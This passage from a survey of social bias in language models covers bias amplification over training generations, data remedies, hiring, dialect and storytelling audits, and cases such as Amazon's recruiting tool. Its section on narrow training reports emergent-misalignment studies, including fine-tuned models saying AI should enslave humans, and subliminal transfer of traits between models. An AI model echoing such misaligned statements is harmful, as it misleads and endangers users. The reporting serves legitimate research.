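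In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern with political slant. They trained GPT-2 on 1,518 American news articles, a third each from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The model then wrote 1,518 articles, which became the only training data for the next generation, and so on for ten generations. They measured each article's slant with a classifier.

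Before this training, the classifier rated 46.8% of GPT-2's articles as right-leaning. Training on the balanced set of real articles raised the figure to 53.7%, although one might have expected it to fall towards a third. It reached 67.6% by the sixth generation and then levelled off. GPT-2 always wrote its most likely next word, which may have caused some of the increase. The text also became less coherent over the generations, which could confuse a classifier trained on human writing, but Wang and colleagues report that the slant grew even when they kept the quality up.

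*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) describes chains of up to 20 generations of small models. Some of these drifted left rather than right, and Falcon3-1B moved slightly further than Llama-3.2-1B. The direction of drift therefore seems to depend on the model.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, asked whether such bias grows before the quality of the text visibly declines. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 real biographies and then for five rounds on its own completions of them. For each profession c they calculated

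EO(c) = TPR(c, men) − TPR(c, women)

where TPR is the share of people in that profession whom the model classifies correctly. They then combined the differences for 28 professions into one gap score.

The gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over the five rounds. It reached 17.9 when each round restarted from the same model, which suggests that the data caused much of the growth and repeated training added to it. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, improved from 16.1 to 10.6. This is weak evidence that the model stayed sound, because the team measured perplexity on each round's own training text, and model-written text is easy to predict. Scores on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32% by the fifth round, but they had barely changed after the first, when the gap score had already risen by 2.7 points.

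The results also differ by prompting method and by measure. With a different way of prompting for biographies, the gap score rose to 18.8 in the second round but was back to 13.5 by the fifth. In the main experiment, the CrowS-Pairs score for gender ended slightly closer to 50% than it began.

### Remedies that change the data

If data can add a bias, changing the data should be able to remove some of it. One method adds a counterfactual copy of each sentence that mentions gender, with the gender swapped, so "the nurse finished her shift" is copied as "the nurse finished his shift". Suppose a corpus has 100 sentences about nurses, 80 with "she" and 20 with "he". After copying, it has 100 of each, and by the cross-entropy argument a perfect learner would give the two pronouns equal probability.

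Properly testing how training data affects bias means training a model from scratch, which takes more than 500 hours of GPU time even for BERT. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) cut this to about 30 hours by training a BERT-like model on only 100 million words. They first applied existing debiasing methods to this small model and to BERT, and the resulting changes in bias and language skill correlated at 0.98 between the two models. They then changed the small model's training corpus in several ways and measured bias with CrowS-Pairs and part of StereoSet.

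| Change to the corpus | Effect on bias | Effect on language skill |
|---|---|---|
| Add gender-swapped copies | Clear reduction | Slower learning at first, then close to the original |
| Duplicate random sentences (control) | Small reduction | Similar loss |
| Delete toxic sentences | Clear reduction | Slight loss |
| Delete as many non-toxic sentences (control) | Smaller reduction | Similar loss |
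| Have a large model rewrite toxic sentences | Small reduction | Slight gain |
| Randomly change references to gender and race | Larger reduction than gender-swapped copies | Slight gain |

The best part of this study is its controls, which show that balancing gender and removing toxic text reduced bias more than just lengthening or shortening the corpus did. The paper presents the effects as curves without exact figures, so their size is harder to judge. But Trhlik and colleagues repeated the gender-swapping experiment with four random seeds and got similar results each time.

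Each remedy has drawbacks. Adding gender-swapped copies made the corpus 59% longer, and automatic swapping can produce false statements, such as a man giving birth. A model trained on a fully swapped corpus also has less chance to learn what proportion of nurses are women. Deleting toxic text removed 3.4% of the sentences, and a filter may also remove people's accounts of abuse they have suffered. Rewriting keeps most of the content, but Trhlik and colleagues suspect that it introduced the larger model's biases.

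Remedies for bias in later training have had mixed results. Li and colleagues tried putting a warning before model-written text, hiding words that identify groups, and penalising differences between the average representations of real and model-written examples. Each helped with only some tasks and mixing ratios. Wang and colleagues found that a method they call Preservation limited GPT-2's political drift when training began with balanced articles, but not when it began with only centrist articles.

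In federated learning, Zhao and colleagues gave less influence to partners whose models scored as more biased:

w(i) = e^(−λ b(i)) / Σ e^(−λ b(j))

Here b(i) measures how far partner i's model is from 50 on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The weighting brought the shared models 0.8 to 2.6 points closer to 50 on CrowS-Pairs, from starting distances of 16 to 21 points. The team used the same two tests to set the weights and to judge success, so the improvement may not extend to other kinds of bias.

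### Narrow training with broad effects

Kabir and colleagues added stereotypes to a model's training data and then measured stereotyping in the model. Other researchers have changed the training data on one subject and found that the model's behaviour also changed on very different subjects.

The best-known case comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security flaws that the user had not requested. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began to give alarming answers to ordinary questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of the trained model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original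 model. For the more capable GPT-4.1, the figure was about 50%.

Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class, so the flawed code alone cannot explain the effect. Betley and colleagues suggest that the apparent intention behind the answers matters, since a programmer who secretly inserts flaws seems malicious and one who helps a teacher does not.

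This is relevant to social bias because the broad change can include prejudice. One of the eight main test questions concerns gender roles, and some of the model's answers praised Nazi ideology, even though the training data contained only code.

Researchers disagree about why the effect spreads. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces it to a persona, or character, already present in the model. In Qwen2.5-14B, four unrelated kinds of bad training data activated the same internal pattern. Blocking that pattern during training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced such answers in up to 45.4% of cases. If this explanation is right, the persona probably comes from earlier training text, in which many people are cruel or bigoted.

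*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow training erodes the good behaviour taught in post-training, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) also considers this kind of forgetting. Erosion is unlikely to be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues found the effect in a base model, which has had no such post-training, though they saw it only when they placed their questions inside computer code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the explanations are hard to test against each other because each is based on different models and data.

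### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A filter can remove prejudiced text only if the prejudice is visible. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first described in 2025, a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. A "teacher" model with an obsession, such as a love of cats, continues sequences of numbers. A "student" model then trains on those numbers and sometimes develops the same obsession.

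*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, but that traits can also pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that handle images, where the transfer grew stronger with more training data.

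How much this matters in practice is uncertain. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. A fondness for cats is also very different from a prejudice about people. Still, Llama was both teacher and student in the bias-inheritance experiment, so features of the biographies that no reader would notice could have contributed to the growing pay gap. Li and colleagues did not test this possibility.

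### Text about how AI behaves

Training corpora also contain descriptions of AI systems, many of them unflattering. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pre-trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on varying amounts of such text. Adding machine-written documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse, while adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them.

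This result resembles an ordinary stereotype more closely than emergent misalignment does, because the model reproduces the corpus's portrayal of a group. Here the group is AI systems, so the portrayal affects how the model acts as well as how it describes others. Tice and colleagues recommend that developers consider alignment when they choose pre-training data, instead of leaving it entirely to post-training.

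### One phenomenon or two

Social bias and broader misalignment are arguably one phenomenon, because both arise when a model generalises from its data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studies the same failure in gender equality, privacy and physical safety. Every training example was acceptable in its own context, so a developer who checked each one separately would find nothing to remove. But the models carried the behaviour into contexts where it was unacceptable. Failures on gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% after it. As a hypothetical example, a model that learns to write convincing dialogue for a 1950s office might then give women careers advice that reflects 1950s attitudes.

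Betley and colleagues distinguish more sharply between harmful stereotypes, which they class among the isolated problems that earlier safety research studied, and emergent misalignment, which spreads across many subjects. The two also seem to arise differently. A stereotype usually appears many times in the training data, so by the cross-entropy argument a model should copy it. With emergent misalignment, a model trained on insecure code can praise the Nazis although the code contains nothing of the kind.

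Emergent misalignment and stereotyping also respond differently to further training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused, whereas OLMo 2's stereotype scores hardly changed throughout post-training. The comparison is rough because the tests are different, but it suggests that a remedy for one problem may not work on the other. Emergent misalignment may itself be more than one problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* describes earlier work in which insecure code led models to seek control and violate privacy, while bad advice led them to make harmful recommendations.

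### Small models and artificial doses

Most of the social-bias experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some used far smaller ones. Trhlik and colleagues showed that their low-compute model is a good stand-in for BERT, but BERT is itself tiny by current standards. Size could matter a great deal, because Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models. An experiment on a small model can therefore miss an effect that appears in a larger one.

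The amounts of bias are artificial as well. Stereotypes made up 0.07% of the text in one experiment and all of the training data in another, and neither figure is an estimate of how much a commercial corpus contains. Machine-written examples may also have unusually strong effects. According to *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, training on incorrect answers written by people caused broad misalignment only if the trained model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

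Several groups have reproduced emergent misalignment with different models and kinds of data. The social-bias results have been checked less. Trhlik and colleagues confirmed earlier findings on gender-swapped text, but the dose effects in Wikipedia and in federated learning were each found by only one team, and they are differences of a few points on tests with well-known faults. Repeating these experiments on a large model would mean paying to pre-train it several times, with and without each change to the corpus.

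## Tests of finished models in hiring, speech and storytelling

Testing a finished model costs far less than training one twice, and outsiders can do it without the developer's help. In the usual method, the audit, researchers send a model the same request many times, changing only a detail that indicates a person's group, such as a name, dialect or accent, and compare the answers. Economists developed the method to test human employers. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with made-up résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and counted how many employers called back.

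In an audit of a model, the bias is the average difference between paired answers:

Δ = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ(A) − yᵢ(B))

Here yᵢ(A) and yᵢ(B) are the model's answers to résumé i with a name typical of group A and group B, respectively, and n is the number of résumés. If a model selects 52% of the résumés for interview under the name Emily and 48% under the name Lakisha, Δ is 4 percentage points. The baseline is equal treatment, since the qualifications are the same under both names.

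*Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models that rank applicants could be about as sensitive to harmless edits unrelated to group membership as to changes of race or gender. If changing the race or gender on one résumé changes the model's output, that is therefore weak evidence of bias. A difference that favors the same group across many résumés is much better evidence, because random effects should cancel out.

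### Why hiring audits disagree

Hiring audits disagree about which groups models favour. Wilson and Caliskan reported in 2024 that models favoured white names over Black ones and men's names over women's. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), An and colleagues asked whether AI could reduce the bias of human recruiters. They reported in 2025 that models scored women higher than similar men but scored Black men lower. Karvonen and Marks found in 2025 that models favoured both women and Black applicants.

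Wilson and Caliskan tested embedding models, which rank applicants by how similar their résumés are to the job advertisement. The two audits from 2025 gave different tasks to chat models, whose developers train them to avoid open prejudice. Results can vary between tasks even within one hiring process. Seshadri and colleagues found that models' résumé summaries differed more often with the applicant's race than with gender, while the ranking models were highly sensitive to both.

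Karvonen and Marks found that telling a model not to discriminate worked well in simple prompts but failed once they added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture. An audit with short, artificial prompts can therefore miss a bias that appears in an employer's software.

Researchers also have to choose how to signal a person's group, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that this choice can change the conclusion. A first name may suggest social class as well as race. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) describes an audit of 18 models using anonymised résumés. The researchers added subtle social and cultural details, using ethnic categories from Singapore's census, and had each model compare every résumé with a neutral version of itself. A fair model would choose the version with added details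 half the time. They found bias despite the anonymity, which is consistent with other details standing in for a name. But a model might favour or penalise any extra detail, so comparing the groups' selection rates with each other is safer than comparing each rate with 50%.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found little discrimination against minority groups on average, but the model weighed the same signs of productivity differently depending on the applicant's combination of characteristics. For instance, a degree might help a man from one group more than a woman from another.

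### Ten models before and after post-training

In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) audited ten models from different developers, with 14 to 35 billion parameters, and compared the base and post-trained versions of each. For each of 76 occupations, they created ten contests between two applicants, drawing realistic skills and work histories from online labour data. They then varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal each of eight combinations of race, gender and age. Each model judged each version of a contest 20 times, with the order of the applicants reversed in half the trials, for a total of 121,600 decisions per model.

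Most of the models preferred Black, female and younger applicants. On average, post-training raised the callback rates of Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, but a few models accounted for most of this increase. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised Black applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training nearly eliminated both penalties. Across the other eight models, the average shift on race was close to zero.

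For age, by contrast, post-training lowered older applicants' callback rate by an average of 3.6 points, and eight of the ten models moved in that direction. Granite 4 went from no age bias to a 10-point penalty for older applicants. Checkpoints of Olmo 3 suggest that training on example answers caused most of the change. That stage also did the most to improve the model's ability to choose applicants by their qualifications, so a developer could not drop it without losing that improvement.

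When many employers use similar models, a shared bias could shut some people out of a whole labour market. Bone and colleagues counted an applicant as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that person less than half the time.

| | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in callbacks explained by qualifications | 9.3% | 16.5% |
| Variation explained by race, gender and age | 1.5% | 1.6% |
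| Applicants systemically excluded | 5.6% | 17.3% |
| Lowest exclusion rate in any group | 2.9% | 12.2% |
| Highest exclusion rate in any group | 8.3% | 21.7% |

If the models decided independently, and each was equally likely to favour either applicant, they would exclude about 1% of applicants by chance. If they agreed perfectly, they would exclude about half, because one applicant in each pair is rejected. Most of the rise in exclusions from 5.6% to 17.3% comes from the models agreeing about qualifications, which employers would want. The differences between groups are harder to defend. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older applicants, compared with 14.5% of younger ones with comparable qualifications.

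Human employers also discriminate. Bone and colleagues cite a large American audit in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants. But some firms discriminated much more than others, so an applicant whom one firm treated unfairly had a better chance at another. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* raises the same concern about hiring software, which is already the subject of lawsuits. However, the experiment may not predict rejection rates in practice, because the models received short lists of skills and jobs instead of full résumés and always had to choose between two people.

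The models as a whole tended to favour Black applicants, but the base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 penalised them. These ten models also rated older applicants lower, whereas ChatGPT rated them higher in the résumé study by Guilbeault and colleagues. These differences are evidence against a simple version of the idea that output mirrors data. Large web corpora contain much the same stereotypes, so if models only copied them, audits should find the same groups favoured in every model and task.

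However, the cross-entropy argument does not imply that a model will copy employers' decisions. A corpus contains few real hiring decisions but many articles about discrimination, diversity policies and advice to recruiters. A model may draw on that text when asked to choose an applicant, and on other text when asked for a story about a carpenter. Recent corpora also include answers written by other post-trained models, so even a base model may have learned some of their tendencies. The hiring audits do not directly support either explanation, but both are consistent with a base model's preference for Black applicants.

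### Dialects and accents

Dialects are useful in audits because a model can react to one even when the text never mentions race. In the 1960s, linguists developed the matched-guise technique, in which listeners rate recordings of one speaker saying the same thing in different accents. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted it to language models, using texts in African American English and Standard American English. They asked the models to describe the writers and match them with jobs.

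When the researchers asked openly about Black people, post-trained models gave more favourable descriptions than older models did. But post-training did not reduce the models' tendency to associate writers of African American English with negative traits and less prestigious jobs. This is probably because developers train models to be careful when a request mentions race, and a sentence in dialect does not mention it.

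Comparing two American dialects cannot show whether a model is reacting to race or to the low prestige of a way of speaking. Abdullah and Orji, at Dalhousie University in Canada, therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. Most speakers of both are Black, but the standard variety has more prestige. According to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026), they wrote 260 sets of sentences, each expressing one meaning in all four varieties. They had ten open models judge the writers as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, to test whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer. They collected more than half a million scores measuring how strongly the models linked each variety to words such as "reliable" and "shady".

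They found that models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. Orji argues that any difference in the answers must come from the dialect, because the meaning is the same. That inference is sound, but a dialect can affect a model in more than one way. Elle's work suggests that models learn less well from African American English than from standard English. Similarly, a model might rate a Pidgin writer as less capable because it misinterprets the sentence, even if it has learned no stereotype about Nigerians. The tenant would lose the flat either way, but training on more Pidgin text might correct the misinterpretation and leave a stereotype in place.

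*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that models show more dialect bias when they compare texts directly. An audit that scores each sentence separately could therefore underestimate the bias of software that compares applicants with one another.

Some models accept speech, and researchers can test them with recordings of the same words in different accents. *VIBE* (2026) reports that accent bias depended heavily on the task. In a collection of recordings by 24 speakers, the average bias score was 8.25 when models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed job candidates. The pattern was the same in a second collection with different accents and sentences, and the models ranked similarly in both (correlation 0.76). With so few speakers, some of the differences could come from individual voices, but the agreement between the collections makes it unlikely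 that they all do.

*The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), an audit with six accents, also found differences by accent in the advice that models gave. The answers were equally respectful in 88% of paired comparisons, but their helpfulness varied more. LFM2-Audio had a gap of 0.59 points between its best-served accent, southern British, and its worst-served, eastern European. Qwen3-Omni had a gap of only 0.14. However, when a language model picked the best and worst answers from small groups, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English. The evidence that accents affect the quality of advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they don't affect its politeness.

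### Associations that a model does not state openly

The difference between what models express openly and what they associate indirectly extends beyond dialect. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight post-trained models that seemed unbiased on standard tests. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words quickly and psychologists compare their speed on stereotyped and counter-stereotyped pairings. The models had no time limit and simply attached one of two names, such as Ben or Julia, to each word in a list. The score is

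b = p₁ + p₂ − 1

where p₁ is the share of words in one category, such as work, that the model gives to the stereotyped name, and p₂ is the same share for the other category, such as home. A score of 0 means no overall preference and 1 means a complete stereotype. If a model gives Ben seven of eight work words and Julia six of eight home words, its score is 0.875 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.625. The eight models showed stereotyped associations across race, gender, religion and health. Models with more stereotyped scores also tended to make more biased decisions, which suggests that the word test measures something that matters in use.

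*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) measured models' effort instead of their answers. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they reply, and the number of tokens in those steps can serve as a rough equivalent of human reaction time. A version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2026.

Lee and Lai told the model to classify men under "career" and women under "family" in one condition, and reversed the pairing in the other. The model then had to classify a single name, such as Steve. In their illustration, the model used 64 reasoning tokens when the pairing matched the stereotype and 192 when it did not. They ran ten such tests with 20 wordings of the request, for a total of 12,920 requests to each commercial model.

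Four of the five models (o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B) used more tokens for the counter-stereotyped pairing in most tests. The fifth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to use more for the stereotyped pairing in tests on race or gender, but showed the same pattern as the others in three tests on less sensitive subjects. Lee and Lai think its safety training led it to produce extra text examining or rejecting the stereotypes.

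Extra tokens are not clear evidence of prejudice. One test was about flowers and insects and another was about musical instruments and weapons, and a model could reasonably use more tokens when told to call flowers unpleasant. An instruction about women and careers might have the same effect simply because the pairing is unusual in text. In that case the extra tokens would reflect an association learned from the corpus, which is what a stereotype is at this level, but they would not show that the model treats women worse.

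*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning reduced stereotyped answers to the word test in GPT and Claude models but made little difference in Gemini and Llama models. A model may need extra steps to overcome an association and still reach a fair answer, so researchers have to measure the number of steps separately from the bias of the answer.

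### Stories in ten languages

A model has more freedom when writing a story than when choosing between two applicants. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) specified one characteristic of the main character, such as religion or income, and let the model invent the rest. They combined 79 of these characteristics with 36 situations, such as a job interview, in ten languages, and native speakers translated the prompts. Twenty-three models wrote about 650,000 stories of roughly 200 words each, and three other language models then extracted details of each main character.

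The researchers looked for characteristics that appeared together unusually often. They measured this as lift, which is PMI without the logarithm. If 5% of all characters worked in finance but 15% of Jewish characters did, the lift would be 3. The team kept the 1,580 statistically significant associations with a lift of at least 2.

Many of these associations were harmless, such as older people being retired. To decide which were harmful, the team asked 247 people in the United Kingdom to rate from 1 to 5 whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype, and counted it as harmful if the median rating was at least 4. Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations and about 200 others. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts, 12 linked Jewish characters to finance, and 10 made wealthy characters Jewish unusually often. More capable models did no better. Claude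 Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a widely used question-and-answer test of bias, but the stories still revealed stereotypes, because a pattern across thousands of stories can't be seen in any single one.

The stereotypes also changed with the language of the prompt. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in no more than two languages, so testing a model only in English will miss many of them. Stories in English often portrayed Latin American immigrants as having little education, while models linked living in the countryside with illiteracy almost only in languages tied to poorer countries. Stories in French, Italian and Dutch shared many harmful associations although Dutch belongs to a different language family, which suggests that shared culture matters more than shared grammar. Le Jeune and colleagues infer that models learn a culture's stereotypes along with its language,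 probably from text in that language.

Instructing the models to avoid stereotypes reduced the harmful associations, but encouraging them to write diverse characters did not. Having models check their own stories seems less promising. Their ratings of harm correlated fairly well with people's, at 0.62, but they rated gender stereotypes as more harmful than people did, and stereotypes about age, religion, education and income as less harmful. Education and income were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful associations.

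The count of harmful associations depends on the judges, almost 90% of whom were white. British participants may not recognise an insult that is obvious to a reader in India or Ukraine, so the true number could be higher. Lift also compares a model's stories only with each other, so it shows that the model links two characteristics but not whether the link is stronger than in the corpus or in the world.

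Tests of AI storytelling conflict on gender as sharply as hiring audits do. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training moved Olmo 3 towards women when it wrote about people at work. But UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026) reports that University of Washington researchers found almost no female characters in children's stories about animals written by six leading models. Perhaps developers have trained models to account for gender when writing about people at work but not about animals. If so, the animal stories may be closer to what the models learned from older children's books.

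### Prejudices about groups that do not exist

In all these audits, the model could have learned about the groups from its training data. In *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed that possibility by inventing the groups. They had more than a dozen models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each round, the model assigned candidates from these groups to jobs and learned whether they succeeded. In the main version, every group had a 90% chance of success at every job.

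The models soon began to reserve certain jobs for certain groups. Newer and larger models did so more strictly than older and smaller ones, and the models assigned jobs less fairly than human players did.

The cause is a trade-off between exploring new options and using one that works. Suppose a model happens to choose a candidate from group A for the first doctor's job, and the candidate succeeds. With no failure to prompt a change, the model chooses from group A again for the next such job, and that candidate will probably also succeed. The model never learns that candidates from other groups would have done equally well. Each decision is sensible for an employer who wants the job filled, but together the decisions exclude most of the population from medicine.

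The training data contained no prejudice about these groups, because they did not exist when the models were trained. The bias came from the models' own decisions and the feedback on them. Training still contributed by giving the models a general tendency to draw conclusions from a few examples. Wu and colleagues point out that the same tendency makes models good at learning new tasks from a short prompt, so developers could not remove it without losing that ability.

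In another version, each group was best at one type of job, with a 90% chance of success there and 75% to 85% at the others. When asked after 40 rounds which group was best at a job, two models were right only 26.3% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four groups. The researchers blame the influence of early results. However, if each round filled one job, 40 rounds gave fewer than three trials for each combination of group and job type, too few for any player to reliably distinguish 90% from 85%. The result is better evidence that models form mistaken beliefs than that a fairer strategy would have found the truth.

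Most of the remedies the team tried had limited success. Cutting the chance of success to 10% made the models explore, but only two combinations of model and prompting method spread jobs as evenly as random assignment. In a version about resettling refugees, most models relied less on ethnic group when they also knew each person's age and education. Knowing hair colour and tattoo shape helped less. Telling models to be fair had a modest effect, but adding diversity to the goal they had to maximise worked very well for almost all of them. If groups really do differ, for example because one has had less schooling, spreading jobs evenly could lower the overall success rate.

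With real groups, inherited and new prejudice could reinforce each other. A stereotype in the training data might determine whom a model hires first, and the success of those people would then appear to confirm the stereotype. Wu and colleagues did not test this combination, but it is a particular concern for software agents that record their past decisions.

### Where an audited bias comes from

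An audit can show that changing the name on a résumé changes a model's answer, but not why. A preference for women could come from the training corpus, post-training or the company's instructions, and would look the same in each case, so testing more résumés would not reveal which one caused it.

Comparing a finished model with its earlier versions can help narrow down where a bias came from. Bone and colleagues had versions of Granite 4 from before and after post-training, so they could tell that its penalty for Black applicants was present before post-training and that its penalty for older applicants appeared only afterward. An audit of the finished model alone would have found almost no racial bias and a large age bias, and could easily have led someone to look for the source of the age bias in the corpus. Outside auditors cannot make this comparison for the most widely used models.

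Similarities between models are weaker evidence. A quarter of the harmful associations in StereoTales appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this to shared pre-training data and similar post-training, but the audit cannot separate the two. The differences between languages point somewhat more towards pre-training if developers work against bias mostly in English, but that is also an inference. In the hiring game, an auditor who saw only the final assignments could wrongly blame the training data for a prejudice that the model had formed a few rounds earlier.

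## Cases from systems in use

An audit of a finished model seldom reveals where a bias came from. For some systems that companies have built or sold, leaks, medical records and court papers provide more evidence. The most useful evidence concerns the training data, and whether the bias disappears when someone changes that data or another part of the system.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

In 2014 a team at Amazon began building software that rated job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the work. By 2015 the company had realised that the software was not rating candidates for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* (Goodman), an article for the American Civil Liberties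 Union, reports that the software marked down résumés containing the word "women's" and candidates from certain women's colleges.

Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018) reports that Amazon's recruiting software learned from ten years of applications, most of which came from men. This is the usual explanation for the software's bias against women. It is plausible but incomplete, because a shortage of women in the data need not lower women's scores. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply to a company, and it hires 10% of each. Penalising the word "women's" would not help a model predict who was hired, because the word is as common among the successful applicants as among the rest.

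The word would count against a candidate if the company had hired women at a lower rate than men, or if the software looked for résumés similar to those of past applicants or current staff, since few of those would contain it. Goodman's account fits the second explanation. A more balanced collection of résumés might correct that fault, but not prejudice in the hiring decisions.

Past data is a much better explanation than a deliberate rule for why Amazon's model penalised the word "women's", because a programmer is unlikely to have written such a rule. But the evidence comes from what insiders told a reporter, and nobody outside Amazon has been able to test the model or examine the résumés.

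Amazon shut down an AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women and also returned results almost at random, according to Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a version of the Reuters report. People often cite this as a case of a company abandoning a tool because of bias, but the near-random results would have given Amazon good reason to drop it even if it had treated men and women alike.

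### Medical cost as a measure of need

The cause is better established for an algorithm that American health-care organisations used to find patients who needed extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues examined it in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm influenced the care of more than 70 million people, according to *AI Can Be a Powerful Social Innovation for Public Health*.

The algorithm used the cost of a patient's health care as a stand-in for medical need. People with more complex needs generally cost more to treat, but spending also depends on access to care. *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* explains that unequal access is the likely reason for the lower spending on Black patients. The algorithm therefore gave them lower risk scores than their health justified.

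Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one will cost $10,000 next year and the other, who finds it harder to see a doctor, will cost $7,000. If both costs are predicted exactly, a programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $8,000 will accept only the first patient, and checking the predictions against actual costs will reveal no error.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with patients' health and found that White patients were far more likely to get into the programme than Black patients who were just as ill. They calculated that correcting this would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

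*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the researchers later developed a corrected algorithm that was both fairer and more accurate. Both improved because the new algorithm replaced the original's wrong target with a better one, although developers often expect to give up some accuracy for fairness.

Whether this counts as data bias depends on the definition, since the spending records could all be accurate. Training on more of the same records would have repeated the error, but changing the label corrected much of it.

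The study covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and Obermeyer and colleagues warned that the findings might not apply elsewhere. The rise from 17.7% to 46.5% is therefore not an estimate for all 70 million people.

### A news tagger that learned from old articles

Some data become biased as language and society change. Researchers at Northeastern University, the University of Copenhagen and Media Cloud, an organisation that studies news coverage, examined this in a program that labels news stories by subject. The program had learned from *New York Times* articles published between 1987 and 2007, and one of its labels was "blacks". The researchers' paper is *Impacts of Racial Bias in Historical Training Data for News AI*, which Savage (2025) summarises in *How dated social beliefs enter modern news analysis through AI tools*.

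The label worked partly as a general detector of stories about racism. The program attached it to articles containing words such as "racial" or "minorities", whichever community the articles were about. For example, it labeled a Fox News story about hatred of Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic this way because the story contained the word "racism".

The category came from the data, since the program could assign only labels it had learned. The category's link with the word "racism" probably did too. If most *Times* articles that mentioned racism in those years were about Black Americans, the word would have been a good predictor of the label, and a program that fitted the articles well would have used it.

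The program also missed some stories that should have had the label. It recognised stories about the Black Lives Matter movement that used the full name but not those that used only "BLM", an abbreviation that came into use after 2007. So a newsroom using the program to measure its coverage of Black Americans would count some stories about other groups and leave out some about the movement.

These two errors need different remedies. Training the program on newer articles could fix its error with "BLM", but would not remove an outdated category. Updating the label's name would not help either, because the program would still attach it to the story about anti-Asian hatred. A test on other *Times* articles from the same period would probably have missed both errors, just as a test on the same managers' later decisions would miss their prejudice. Rahul Bhargava, one of the researchers, advises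 newsrooms to consider the historical biases in a model's data before they adopt it.

### Gemini's false history in 2024

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of America's Founding Fathers and of Nazi-era German soldiers as people of colour. On 21 February, Google apologised for "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and said that its attempts to create a "wide range" of results had missed the mark (AllSides, *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, 2024). The next day, Google announced that it would stop Gemini from generating pictures of people while it worked on a correction.

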